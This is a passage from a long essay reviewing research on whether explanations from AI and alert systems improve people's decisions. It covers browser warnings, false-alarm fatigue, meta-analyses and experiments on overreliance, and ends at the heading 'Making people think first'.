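Browser warnings are the best record of what ordinary people do, because browsers can log responses during everyday use. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, observed more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They also continued past a third of Firefox's SSL warnings, which appear when a browser cannot confirm that it has a secure connection to the right website. Most people turned back, contrary to a common belief that everybody ignores such warnings. The figures do not show whether they did so because they understood the danger.

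In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt and colleagues tried to make Chrome's warning easier to understand and more effective. An ideal warning would tell users where the threat comes from, what data is at risk and whether the alert might be a false positive, according to eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings*. For example, a website with faulty settings can trigger a warning even though nobody is attacking the connection. The team lowered the text from an eleventh-grade to a sixth-grade reading level, but comprehension did not rise markedly.

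The field experiment compared three designs, counting a response as safe if the user did not continue to the site. According to Felt's slides, 30.9% of 4,551 responses to the old warning were safe. The first redesign raised this to 32.1% of 4,075, a difference small enough to be chance, and the final design to 58.3% of 4,644. After Google released the final design, the share of safe responses in everyday use rose from 37% to 62%, according to Help Net Security's *Browser security warning redesigned with partial success*.

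Felt and colleagues attribute the success to "opinionated design", which uses visual cues to make the safe choice prominent and the unsafe one less attractive. They write that they failed to produce a warning that people understood. Behaviour changed substantially, but comprehension hardly improved. An alert can get people to act without giving them a reason they can use, so a high rate of compliance doesn't prove that an explanation worked.

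The result also complicates experiments on explanations. If the explained version of an alert has a larger box, a brighter colour or a more prominent button, any change in behaviour may come from those features instead of the explanation. Researchers would have to keep the layout the same and vary only the reason. The APOLLO team gave its own warnings the same layout, reused from an earlier warning, but the browser warnings in its comparison had different layouts.

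Design cues also change how people respond to true and false alarms alike. The extra people who turned back in Chrome included some who faced an attack and some who only wanted to visit a badly configured site, and the adherence rate counts both as successes. Felt ended her slides with a list of remaining tasks. The first was to warn people only when they are under attack. On the daughter's phone, a large red "Check now" button might get her out of bed more reliably than a sentence about the hallway sensor, but it would work just as well when only a laundry basket had fallen over.

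### After a run of false alarms

People who receive many false alarms may stop responding to alerts, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Some loss of response is reasonable, because each false alarm is evidence that the next alert may also be false. Suppose the daughter initially believes that one alert in ten is real, as firmly as if she had already seen ten alerts, one of them real. After ten false alarms in a row, she should put the chance of a real fall at one in 20. That is still well above her threshold of one in 50, which she would reach only after 40 false alarms in a row.

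If she stops responding after ten, she is ignoring alerts that are worth checking. But if broken sleep makes each check two and a half times as burdensome, her threshold rises to one in 20, and she is no longer wrong to stop after ten. An apparent loss of trust can therefore be a sensible response to tiredness, and a better explanation of the alerts would not necessarily reverse it.

Trust can also drop further than the errors justify. People tend to lose more trust in an automated aid when it fails at something they find easy. Many false fall alarms seem to be failures of this kind, since anyone in the room could see that a basket had fallen and not a person.

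Henkel, Haesler and colleagues (2025), in *The House That Saves Me?*, studied a home that responds to dangers automatically, for instance by closing windows. They recorded the impressions of 48 people in a laboratory home and then interviewed 16 people, partly about false alarms and unwanted actions. They conclude that handling false alarms poorly can make people mistrustful and feel they have lost control. They also cite earlier work on alert fatigue, in which people take important warnings less seriously after receiving too many. Their own studies measured perceptions and preferences and did not test whether people ignored a later warning.

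The closest test of whether an explanation can protect trust comes from a much older paper, *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003). In its three studies, students at Cameron University in Oklahoma viewed slides of terrain and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated aid. At first they considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err.

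The explanation made people trust the aid more and rely on it more, even when the trust was unwarranted. Knowing why the aid sometimes failed kept people from relying too little on a good one, but encouraged them to rely too much on a poor one. Explaining why errors happen makes them seem less alarming, but it doesn't make them less frequent or, by itself, show which answers are wrong. Similarly, a notice that falling objects can trigger the sensors might keep the daughter responding to alerts, whether or not the system is reliable enough to justify it.

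Dzindolet and colleagues explained why an aid might err in general. They did not test explanations of specific errors, such as a message from a fall detector the next morning: "Last night's alert was false. A laundry basket fell over in the hallway." An experiment on whether such messages prevent the cry-wolf effect would have to expose people to the same series of false alarms, explain the alarms to a random half, and then compare how many in each group respond to a real alert. None of the studies described here did this. The experiment would also need a version with an unreliable detector, since continued compliance is only a success if the alerts are reliable enough to justify it.

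Such a message explains the last alarm, but it gives the daughter a reason to take the next one more seriously only if her mother then moves the basket. Moving it removes one source of false alarms, so the next alert is more likely to be real.

A series of messages could be more useful if it showed a pattern. Suppose that 90 of 100 alerts are false, and that 60 of the false ones occur while a cleaner is in the flat, whereas all ten real falls happen at other times. If the daughter knows this, she can phone the cleaner about those 60 alerts. A quarter of the remaining 40 are real, compared with a tenth of all 100. That higher share gives her a reason to keep getting up at night, even if she does not forgive the system's mistakes.

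## Do explained recommendations lead to better decisions than unexplained ones?

Few studies compare true alerts with false ones, but many compare correct recommendations with incorrect ones. In these experiments a system proposes an answer, such as that an applicant suits a job, and a person accepts or rejects it. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (XAI stands for explainable AI), combined 27 articles that measured how often people chose correctly. People given explained recommendations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people given no advice. They did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people given unexplained recommendations, so most of the benefit came from the recommendation itself.

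A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) reports a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points for the accuracy of 300 people. A difference of 0.52 standard deviations would therefore be almost six percentage points, and a difference of 0.09 would be about one. With a difference of 0.09, a randomly chosen person with explanations would score higher than a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time.

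### How 27 articles become one average

Haag put tests about food and tests about borrowers on one scale by calculating a standardised mean difference for each result. This is the gap between two groups' average accuracy, divided by the spread of individual scores. Haag then averaged these differences, giving more weight to results with less random error, which mostly come from larger groups. Haag assumed that explanations truly help more in some settings than in others, and estimated the average of those effects. The 95% interval for that average runs from 0.01 to 0.16.

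The interval describes uncertainty about the average effect, and a particular system's effect can lie far outside it. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern across nine articles in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Explained advice beat no advice by 0.59, but it beat unexplained advice by only 0.07, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30 for the second comparison. They also estimated that the true effect of explained over unexplained advice in another study would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74. With a spread of 11 percentage points, that range runs from a loss of six points to a gain of eight.

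In Haag's comparison with unexplained advice, about half of the variation between results went beyond what chance would produce, which researchers call heterogeneity. Removing five unusual results cut that share to 15% and left the average at 0.10. Most of the experiments thus fit a small positive effect, but a few differ sharply.

An effect this small is very hard to detect in a single experiment. With 50 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.4 in either direction. Researchers would need roughly 1,900 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.09. A typical experiment that finds no significant benefit therefore rules out a large gain but not a small one.

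Haag also rated the studies for risk of bias. Common problems were unclear assignment to groups, participants excluded after assignment, and possible selective reporting of results.

| Studies included | Explained minus unexplained advice |
|---|---|
| All | 0.09 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05, not significant |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 |
| All except high risk | 0.07, just short of significance |

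Haag concludes that 0.09 is probably an overestimate. However, only four of the 33 experiments in the 27 articles were rated high-risk. The pattern also reverses in the comparison with no advice, where the benefit was larger in low-risk studies (0.62) than in studies with some concerns (0.37).

The type of explanation did not account for the differences. The estimates were 0.11 for feature importance, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations, but gaps of this size could easily arise by chance. The counterfactual estimate is especially imprecise, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.21, so the three types could still differ. Haag suggests that an explanation helps when its form suits the task, which depends on more than its type. Heat maps, for example, count as feature importance whether they highlight words in a résumé or a spot on a circuit board, but experiments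 with those two materials had very different results.

### Gains and losses that cancel out

An average near zero can mean that explanations change nothing. It can also mean that they lead people to accept more recommendations of every kind, as the tools for judging attacks on drones did, so that gains on right advice cancel losses on wrong advice. Suppose a system gives 100 recommendations, 75 right and 25 wrong:

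| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 60 of 75 | 66 of 75 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 15 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| Correct decisions | 75 | 75 |

Accuracy stays at 75%, so a meta-analysis would show an effect of zero. But people now accept 16 wrong recommendations instead of 10, and reject 9 right ones instead of 15. If accepting a wrong recommendation does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the total harm rises from 65 units to 89.

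The balance also depends on how often the system is right:

change in accuracy = share of right advice × rise in its acceptance − share of wrong advice × rise in its acceptance

In the example, explanations raise acceptance of right advice by 8 percentage points and of wrong advice by 24. If people reacted the same way to a system that was right 90% of the time, the explanations would raise accuracy by 4.8 points. With a system that was right half the time, accuracy would fall by 8 points. Two teams could therefore test the same explanation on equally credulous people and publish opposite results because their systems differed in accuracy. Haag could not check how much of the variation in results comes from this, because most of the studies did not report the necessary measures.

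Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, measured responses to right and wrong advice separately. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from a system that was right 75% of the time. With written explanations, people followed right advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9% without them, and overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, down from 40.0%. By the formula, that is a net gain of about three points, which came entirely from people accepting advice more often.

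Fluent explanations from a language model have not changed this pattern. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict strangers' incomes or whether students would pass a course. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, supplied predictions and, for most participants, written explanations. The explanations led people to follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong, and accuracy did not change significantly.

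Sometimes explanations barely change accuracy, whether the AI is right or wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants solved visual puzzles after seeing an AI's prediction, and again after seeing an explanation. When the prediction was wrong, they were correct 33.67% of the time at both stages. When it was right, their accuracy fell from 64.81% to 62.04%. The difference between these two changes was well within chance.

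### Wrong advice about job applicants

An explanation ought to be most useful when it exposes a mistake. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments that tested this with 1,403 students and human resources employees. Participants acted as recruiters for a car company and judged 16 résumés against a list of criteria, which half the applicants met. Except in the control groups, participants also saw a recommendation for each applicant, and a quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

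Three of the experiments, all with students, compared AI recommendations with and without explanations. Two used heat maps, which coloured the words in the résumé by their importance to the system. Some participants found these overwhelming, so the final experiment instead showed a bar for each criterion, green if the applicant fully met it and red if not. A row of green bars next to the verdict "unsuitable" would have clearly signalled an error.

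| Experiment | No advice | Unexplained advice | Explained advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps, 60 seconds per résumé (328 people) | 70.6% correct | 73.7% | 74.4% |
| Heat maps, no time limit (143 people) | 72.7% | 72.8% | 73.6% |
| Bars for each criterion (320 people) | 72.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% |

Explanations raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.7 points, in line with Haag's average, but none of these gains was significant. When the advice was wrong, people chose correctly only 61% to 63% of the time, about ten points less often than people without advice. Explanations did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy. The estimated effect of heat maps was to help people reject wrong advice under a time limit but to hinder them without one, so lack of time is unlikely to be why heat maps failed.

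The bars did affect confidence. Compared with people who received no advice, those who received wrong advice were less confident in their decisions when it came without an explanation and more confident when it came with the bars, although they were no better at spotting the error. That added confidence could make a recruiter less likely to ask a colleague to look at the résumé.

As with the plates of food, the result depends on the comparison group. In the experiment with the 60-second limit, only the group that received explained advice did significantly better than the group without advice, but people who received the recommendation alone did almost as well as those who also received an explanation.

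Alufaisan and colleagues asked 300 participants to read short profiles and predict either whether someone had a high income or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The system advising them was right about 84% of the time on income and 69% on reoffending. Its advice made participants more accurate on income but not on reoffending. Explaining the advice with short rules, generated by the Anchors method, made no significant difference to accuracy on either task.

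Alufaisan and colleagues argue that their experiment was large enough to find a practically relevant effect, but they planned it to detect a medium-sized one, so it could have missed a gain of one or two points. Their participants also described their own reliance on the AI poorly. Of those who saw recommendations, 80 said they based their decisions mainly on the profile and did not mention the AI, while only 16 said they mainly followed it. Yet participants tended to be more accurate if the AI happened to be more accurate in the cases they saw.

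### Lay readers of medical information

Explanations sometimes expose a mistake. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) asked 4,302 people recruited online in 2019 to decide whether a sentence from a radiology report described something normal or abnormal. Some participants saw no prediction, some saw an AI's prediction, and others also saw the words the prediction depended on. For the sentence "The external canal is clear, and the tympanic membrane is normal", those words were "normal" and "clear".

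Each person judged one sentence, and Genc and colleagues combined the answers of at least three people by majority vote. Among sentences that the majority had misread without AI, explanations raised accuracy from 76.4% to 88.9% when the AI's prediction was right and from 25% to 50% when it was wrong. For sentences that people had understood without help, explanations made no significant difference.

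The readers who first got a sentence wrong were not the ones who later saw the prediction, so these percentages do not track people changing their minds. The numbers are also fairly small. Of the 1,048 majority answers, 184 concerned difficult sentences, and only some of those came with a wrong prediction. Genc and colleagues describe the assignment to groups as random, but they posted the tasks in successive batches, each for a single condition, so differences between the people available at different times could have contributed to the result.

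Still, the gain on wrong predictions has a plausible cause, since the model often based those predictions on words that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, such as "left" or "canal". A reader who sees "left" given as a sign of disease has good reason to doubt the prediction, even without medical training. The explanations of software flaws in the previous section gave readers no such clue, because a separate model wrote a believable description even when no flaw existed. A faithful explanation can reveal an error when the system's actual reasons look absurd to the reader, but not when they look sensible.

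It is also unclear when these explanations helped. The abstract states that they were more effective when the AI was confident, but the regression results show a clear effect when its confidence was low and almost none when it was high. The results for readers' own confidence are more consistent, and show that explanations helped with sentences people felt unsure about.

Prior knowledge also affects trust. In *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker Apps*, Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021) showed 750 healthy people a video of a chatbot that diagnosed either migraine or temporal arteritis, a much less familiar inflammation of arteries in the head. The chatbot gave either no explanation or one of three kinds: the symptoms that had influenced the diagnosis, a counterfactual explanation, or social proof (an appeal to other people).

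The kind of explanation made no significant difference to trust for either migraine or temporal arteritis, though the differences were larger for temporal arteritis. The disease mattered more, with trust differing significantly between the two diseases in three of the four versions, including the one without an explanation. Woodcock and colleagues infer that people need explanations mainly for illnesses they do not know, which is reasonable but goes somewhat beyond their results.

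The participants had no symptoms and made no decision about treatment. A symptom checker is useful if people with a dangerous illness see a doctor and people with a harmless one do not worry unnecessarily. Higher trust in the chatbot would help patients it diagnosed correctly but make misdiagnosed patients less safe.

### Heat maps that pointed to the defect

The strongest evidence for explanations comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In 2021 the researchers asked workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland to inspect images of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Every worker saw the image, a reference picture of a faultless board, and an AI's quality score from 0 to 100. A random half also saw a heat map that marked where a defect might be. The researchers repeated the task with laypeople recruited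 online, and in 2024 ran a similar experiment with radiologists who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays.

The table gives each result first with the score alone and then with the heat map. Balanced accuracy is the average of a person's accuracy on faulty items and their accuracy on faultless ones, so someone who approved every board would score 50%.

| | Factory workers (48) | Laypeople, same task (288) | Radiologists (113) |
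|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% → 96.3% | 81.4% → 87.6% | 79.1% → 83.8% |
| Followed right predictions | 93.5% → 98.6% | 92.9% → 95.2% | 72.4% → 82.1% |
| Overruled wrong predictions | 86.4% → 96.9% | 65.8% → 79.1% | 57.7% → 50.8% |

These gains are far above Haag's average. The reported errors imply standardised differences of roughly 1.0 for the factory workers, 0.4 for the laypeople and 0.5 for the radiologists. The heat maps did not slow anyone down, and the factory workers who had them also found 93% of the defects, compared with 82% without them.

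In the circuit board task, people with heat maps accepted more correct predictions and rejected more wrong ones, so their improvement did not depend on the system usually being right. Radiologists with heat maps improved only because they followed correct predictions more often. They overruled fewer wrong ones, though Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for this difference. They wrongly suspected lesions less often but did not find more of them, since both groups detected 90.4%.

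Expertise cannot explain why heat maps helped so much in the factory task. Laypeople gained 6.3 points from them, while workers with an average of almost 14 years' experience gained 7.7. Exclusions left only 430 of the 861 laypeople who started (including a group without AI), so the result applies to fairly attentive people. The radiologists had comparable experience in their own profession, yet heat maps did not help them catch the AI's errors.

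Ease of checking fits the results better. If a heat map marks a corner of a circuit board, an inspector can compare that corner with the reference picture and see whether a part is missing. Chest X-rays have no such reference picture, because healthy chests differ. This is why Senoner and colleagues gave laypeople the factory task. But the two tasks also differed in the accuracy of the AI, the heat-map method and the participants, so the comparison cannot prove that the reference picture made the difference. Giving the picture to only half the inspectors could test this.

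Résumés are harder to check than they seem, even though participants had both the text and the list of criteria. A heat map can highlight only words that are there, so it cannot mark a required qualification that the applicant lacks. The reader must search the whole résumé to confirm that it is missing. On a circuit board, by contrast, the reference picture shows where the missing part should have been.

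Like the highlighted hotel reviews, the heat maps may have helped simply by showing people where to look. An equally accurate map of suspicious places from another source might have worked just as well.

The daughter who receives a fall alert is less able to check the explanation than the inspectors are. "Sudden drop in the hallway" also gives a location, but she cannot see the hallway from her bed. The explanation would be easier to use if it came with something she could check, such as a live sensor reading that showed whether anyone had moved since the alert.

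### Does expertise help?

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help professionals, who might be expected to benefit more than laypeople because they can compare an explanation with what they know. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 scoping review, covers 13 studies that measured clinicians' performance with explained AI. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explanations made performance worse. This count ignores the size of the studies, but it does not suggest that explanations reliably improve the decisions of people with medical training.

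*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which expert dermatologists did no better with explained advice than with unexplained advice. Combining independent judgements from people and the AI raised accuracy by three percentage points. Across 16 sets of results with explained advice, most of them from laypeople, this method was more accurate than the explained advice in 11. It failed mainly on a task that involved spotting deceptive hotel reviews, where people were barely better than chance without help, because combining judgements only works if the human ones contain useful information.

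Expertise also gave little protection against bad advice in the résumé experiments. Cecil and colleagues repeated an early experiment, which used unexplained advice, with 242 human resources employees. When the advice was wrong, the employees chose correctly 56% of the time and students 58%. The employees had only about three years' experience on average, and they did not take part in the experiments with explanations, so we don't know whether experienced recruiters would make better use of the bars.

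Experts may benefit more from learning when to delegate to an AI. In two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts made predictions and could delegate any of them to an AI. Those who first received a global explanation of the AI became better at judging their own ability, which led them to delegate more often and more effectively. An explanation can therefore improve decisions about who should do a task without helping anyone evaluate a particular recommendation.

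### Finding out which decisions were right

People cannot learn which explanations come with good advice if they never find out how their decisions turned out. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) reanalysed 74 studies of people working with AI. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case.

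Berger and colleagues measured synergy, which is how much better or worse a person with AI performs than the better of the two alone. When people had explanations but no feedback, synergy was clearly negative, at −0.31 standard deviations. With both, it was 0.30, although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. They conclude that explanations help only if people can use feedback to learn when the AI is reliable.

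This test is stricter than Haag's, and the two sets of figures are not comparable. The laypeople who inspected circuit boards scored six percentage points higher with heat maps than with unexplained advice, but their synergy was negative because they still scored eight points below the AI alone. Negative synergy for explanations without feedback therefore does not mean the explanations did harm.

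None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so the ones that provided it may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks or better explanations. Only 24 of the 370 results combined explanations with feedback. Berger and colleagues checked several such differences, and the pattern held. But two experiments described above are evidence against feedback as a simple remedy. Alufaisan and colleagues and Marusich and colleagues told participants after every decision whether they had been right, and explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in either experiment. Marusich and colleagues gave each person only 20 test cases after six practice rounds, which may be too few to learn which reasons to distrust.

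Feedback outside the laboratory is often late or incomplete. A lender sees whether approved borrowers repay but never learns whether the people it refused would have, so a clerk could follow a misleading reason for refusal for years without discovering a mistake. The daughter learns what happened whenever she checks an alert. But if she ignores one after a real fall, and her mother gets up unaided and doesn't mention it, she will remember the alert as another false alarm.

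## Why do people follow wrong advice that comes with a reason?

In many of these experiments, explanations made people accept more advice, both right and wrong. Researchers have proposed several causes. People may take any explanation as a sign that the system is competent, or they may find it too much trouble to check. The explanation may change what they pay attention to and how far they trust their own judgement. Or they may know too little about the subject to notice that the explanation makes no sense. These causes can all be partly true, but they call for different remedies. Making a loan clerk wait before she accepts a recommendation could help if she tends not to check, but not if she knows too little to recognise a bad reason.

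### A reason as a sign of competence

If the mere presence of a reason persuades people, a reason with no content, which psychologists call "placebic", should work about as well as a real one. In a 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, a stranger asked people at a photocopier for permission to go first. When the stranger had five pages, 60% agreed to a bare request, 93% agreed when the stranger added "because I have to make copies", and 94% agreed when the stranger gave a real reason, being in a rush. With 20 pages, 24% agreed with or without the empty reason, and 42% agreed with the real one. People apparently ignored the content of the reason only when the request was small.

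In 2019, Eiband and colleagues had thirty people use a software prototype that gave nutrition advice with real explanations, explanations with no real information, or none. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. However, the groups were small, and trust ratings cannot show whether anyone would have followed bad advice.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, measured behaviour on a much larger scale. They recruited 1,626 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small jobs and analysed about 100 in each condition. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions, about as often as people working alone. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its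 confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted text for the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as one would expect if people are persuaded by any reason, good or bad.

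Other results fit that account less well. In some conditions, when the AI was unsure, the explanation also included reasons for the second most likely answer. People then agreed with the AI less often, so the content mattered. On book reviews, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect that most people could spot these mistakes themselves. Participants learned the correct answer after every review, so they may have become more careful after seeing a few obvious errors.

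The experiment also had no group with empty explanations. For the logic questions, the researchers wrote an argument for every wrong answer, in the same tone as the arguments for right ones. People may have followed wrong advice because the argument was good, rather than simply because there was one.

Explanations may also have added little because people could already tell from the AI's confidence figure which answers to doubt. Of the 50 beer reviews, the AI got 7 of the 25 with lower confidence wrong, compared with 1 of the other 25.

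### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people who follow wrong advice have often made a reasonable choice about effort. On this account, a person checks advice when

chance that the advice is wrong × gain from catching the error > effort of checking

If advice is wrong one time in five and catching an error is worth 10 units of effort, checking is worthwhile when it takes less than 2 units. Someone who can solve an easy puzzle alone with 1 unit of effort will check with or without an explanation. If a hard puzzle takes 8 units to solve alone, the same person will accept the advice unless an explanation brings the effort of checking below 2. An explanation that takes as much work to check as doing the task alone makes no difference. Vasconcelos and colleagues believe that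 most earlier experiments used such explanations. For instance, adding up the calories of listed ingredients is about as much work as judging the whole plate.

In a test of this account, 340 people in the United States had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half the participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall. The mazes measured 10, 25 or 50 squares along each side.

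Among people who saw only the suggested exit, overreliance was higher in medium mazes than in easy ones. The highlighted route reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes but made no clear difference in easy or medium ones, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected a reduction in medium mazes too. In further experiments (731 people took part overall), overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to follow, such as a highlighted route rather than written directions like "left, up, right". Overreliance also fell when correct answers earned more money.

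Mazes suit this account unusually well because anyone can see when a route goes through a wall, which proves the answer is wrong. Few explanations offer such proof. The daughter can read "sudden drop: +0.45" in a second, but it doesn't help her tell whether her mother is on the floor. This suggests a stricter rule, that an explanation helps only if it lets a person verify the answer. The earlier results fit this rule, since inspectors could check circuit boards easily and résumés were harder to check.

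Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) go further in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, arguing that the field should stop trying to win users' trust with explanations of opaque models and instead have qualified experts test the models' predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. The paper includes no experiment of its own. The daughter could learn from such testing how often alerts are right, which she badly needs to know, but not whether the alert at 02:14 is right.

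*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) studied people who could check the AI's answer. In the study, 208 native English speakers, recruited online, saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. A language model labelled each claim true or false, gave its certainty as a percentage, and got half of the claims wrong. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict on the same screen with a click. They had five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

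One group read reasons for the verdict, and another read reasons for the AI's certainty or uncertainty. The third group read what was in effect a placebo explanation, a text that only repeated the verdict and the percentage.

| | Empty text | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |
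| Opened all the documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Reported using the explanation | 34% | 61% | 59% |

The type of text made no significant difference to how often people used the verdicts, right or wrong, but it did change how they checked them. People with real reasons opened fewer documents, as the effort account predicts if reading a summary replaces the harder work of reading the sources. They still did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts. The reasons quoted or summarised the documents, so a reader who opened one could see whether it supported the AI's verdict. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

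Easy access to the documents probably mattered as well. In earlier studies that put the evidence behind links to other websites, only 10% to 28% of people clicked. But those studies used different tasks, and all three of Warren and colleagues' groups had the documents, so their experiment cannot show how many more wrong verdicts people would have accepted without them. Participants could also avoid a decision by choosing "Do more research", whereas a clerk with a queue of applications has to decide.

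The third group's behaviour is evidence against the idea that people will accept any reason. These people noticed that their text explained nothing, said they used it less, and consulted the documents instead. They still rated its usefulness 4.7 out of 7 on average, not far below the 5.1 and 5.0 for the real explanations. Usefulness ratings would therefore be a poor way to find out whether an explanation has any content.

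People who trusted the AI less tended to use the documents more, and one explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". In the formula, distrust raises the estimated chance of an error, which makes checking worthwhile. An explanation that makes a system seem competent has the opposite effect, even if it also makes checking easier.

### Attention and self-doubt

An explanation can also change how people approach a task, which can do harm even when nobody blindly obeys the system. *Knowing (Not) to Know* summarises a 2023 study by Bauer and colleagues, who found that explanations of individual predictions shifted how people processed information, sometimes towards confirming what they already believed. A clerk who is wary of self-employed applicants might read "self-employed: −0.20", become warier, and then overlook a good reason to approve the next self-employed applicant.

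*Knowing (Not) to Know* found that a global explanation of an AI helped experts judge their own ability. Its experiments involved 149 German estate agents, who predicted the listing prices of flats, and 200 finance and insurance professionals, who predicted whether borrowers would repay. Their self-assessment improved mainly when the explanation showed that the AI reasoned differently from them, which reduced their overconfidence. They did not solve the tasks differently or understand the AI any better.

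Self-doubt helped these professionals because they had been overconfident, but it could harm someone whose confidence was justified. If a clerk sees that the system uses a factor she ignored, she may think she missed something, even when she was right to ignore it. The two experiments do not show how often this happens. Participants decided whether to delegate each case without seeing the AI's prediction, so they had no chance to abandon a correct answer after seeing a wrong one.

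Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) observed such reversals in *Unveiling the hidden layer*. In March 2025 they asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. About half of them also saw SHAP scores for the car's features. The researchers had tampered with the AI's data so that the AI was right only half the time.

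On average, participants gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one 1.0 times and replaced a wrong answer with the AI's correct one 0.6 times, so consulting the AI made their answers slightly worse. People who considered the AI competent, or held it responsible for the outcome, were more likely to give up correct answers. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to follow wrong advice by making a system seem more transparent, which raises trust and shifts responsibility to the AI. They also found that transparency itself helped people resist wrong advice, but this effect was weaker.

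The evidence for the whole chain is weak. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanation, and it correlated slightly with belief in the AI's competence (0.10), with holding the AI responsible (0.10) and with following wrong advice (0.11). With 200 people, correlations this small could easily be chance. The last correlation means that people who saw an explanation abandoned about 0.3 more correct answers each over the twelve cars.

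The stronger links are correlations between things the researchers measured, so cause and effect could be reversed. Participants rated the AI's competence after the task, when those who had often followed its advice had a motive to think well of it. The shift of responsibility is still worth testing directly, especially among clerks, who may find it easier to turn someone down if the reason appears on the screen.

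### Reasons that only an insider could doubt

A person can catch a bad reason only by knowing something that conflicts with it. A daughter would dismiss an alert that said her mother had fallen on the stairs if her mother's flat had no stairs. She would not know to dismiss "signal variance 4.2 on channel 3", even if it were equally absurd.

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, compared a familiar subject with an unfamiliar one. Some participants saw an app that judged whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving, and others saw one that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. The researchers made the chemical cases by relabelling the alcohol cases. For example, they changed units of alcohol to a pH value but kept the number the same. Participants studied 16 cases with the app's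 decisions and explanations, then decided in 16 new cases, without the app, whether they would drive or handle the chemical.

In one experiment the app was always right. In another it was always wrong and gave reversed explanations, for example that someone was under the limit because he drank on an empty stomach. The table shows how often people's own decisions matched what the app would have decided. Guessing would produce a match 50% of the time.

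| | Alcohol limit | Chemical safety |
|---|---|---|
| App always right (173 people) | 63% | 57% |
| App always wrong (186 people) | 43% | 53% |

When an app gave wrong advice about alcohol, people resisted it and found its explanations unhelpful. With chemicals, they agreed with the wrong app almost as often as with the right one, and found its explanations more helpful than the alcohol group did. Whether the wrong explanations were counterfactual or used "because" made no difference to people's decisions. This fits earlier research cited in *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), in which plausible advice led people to trust incorrect information, especially if they had little prior knowledge.

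The experiments cannot show how much the explanations contributed, because every participant received them. The wrong decisions alone might have misled people about chemicals just as much. The chemical app was also fictional, so its "wrong" answers did not contradict any real fact participants could have known. The task tested what people had learned from the app, whereas someone who receives a recommendation can see it while deciding.

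Knowing the subject also does not guarantee that people will reject wrong advice, as the results for human resources employees and radiologists showed. Laypeople, however, could sometimes see that a medical reason was absurd.

### Making people think first

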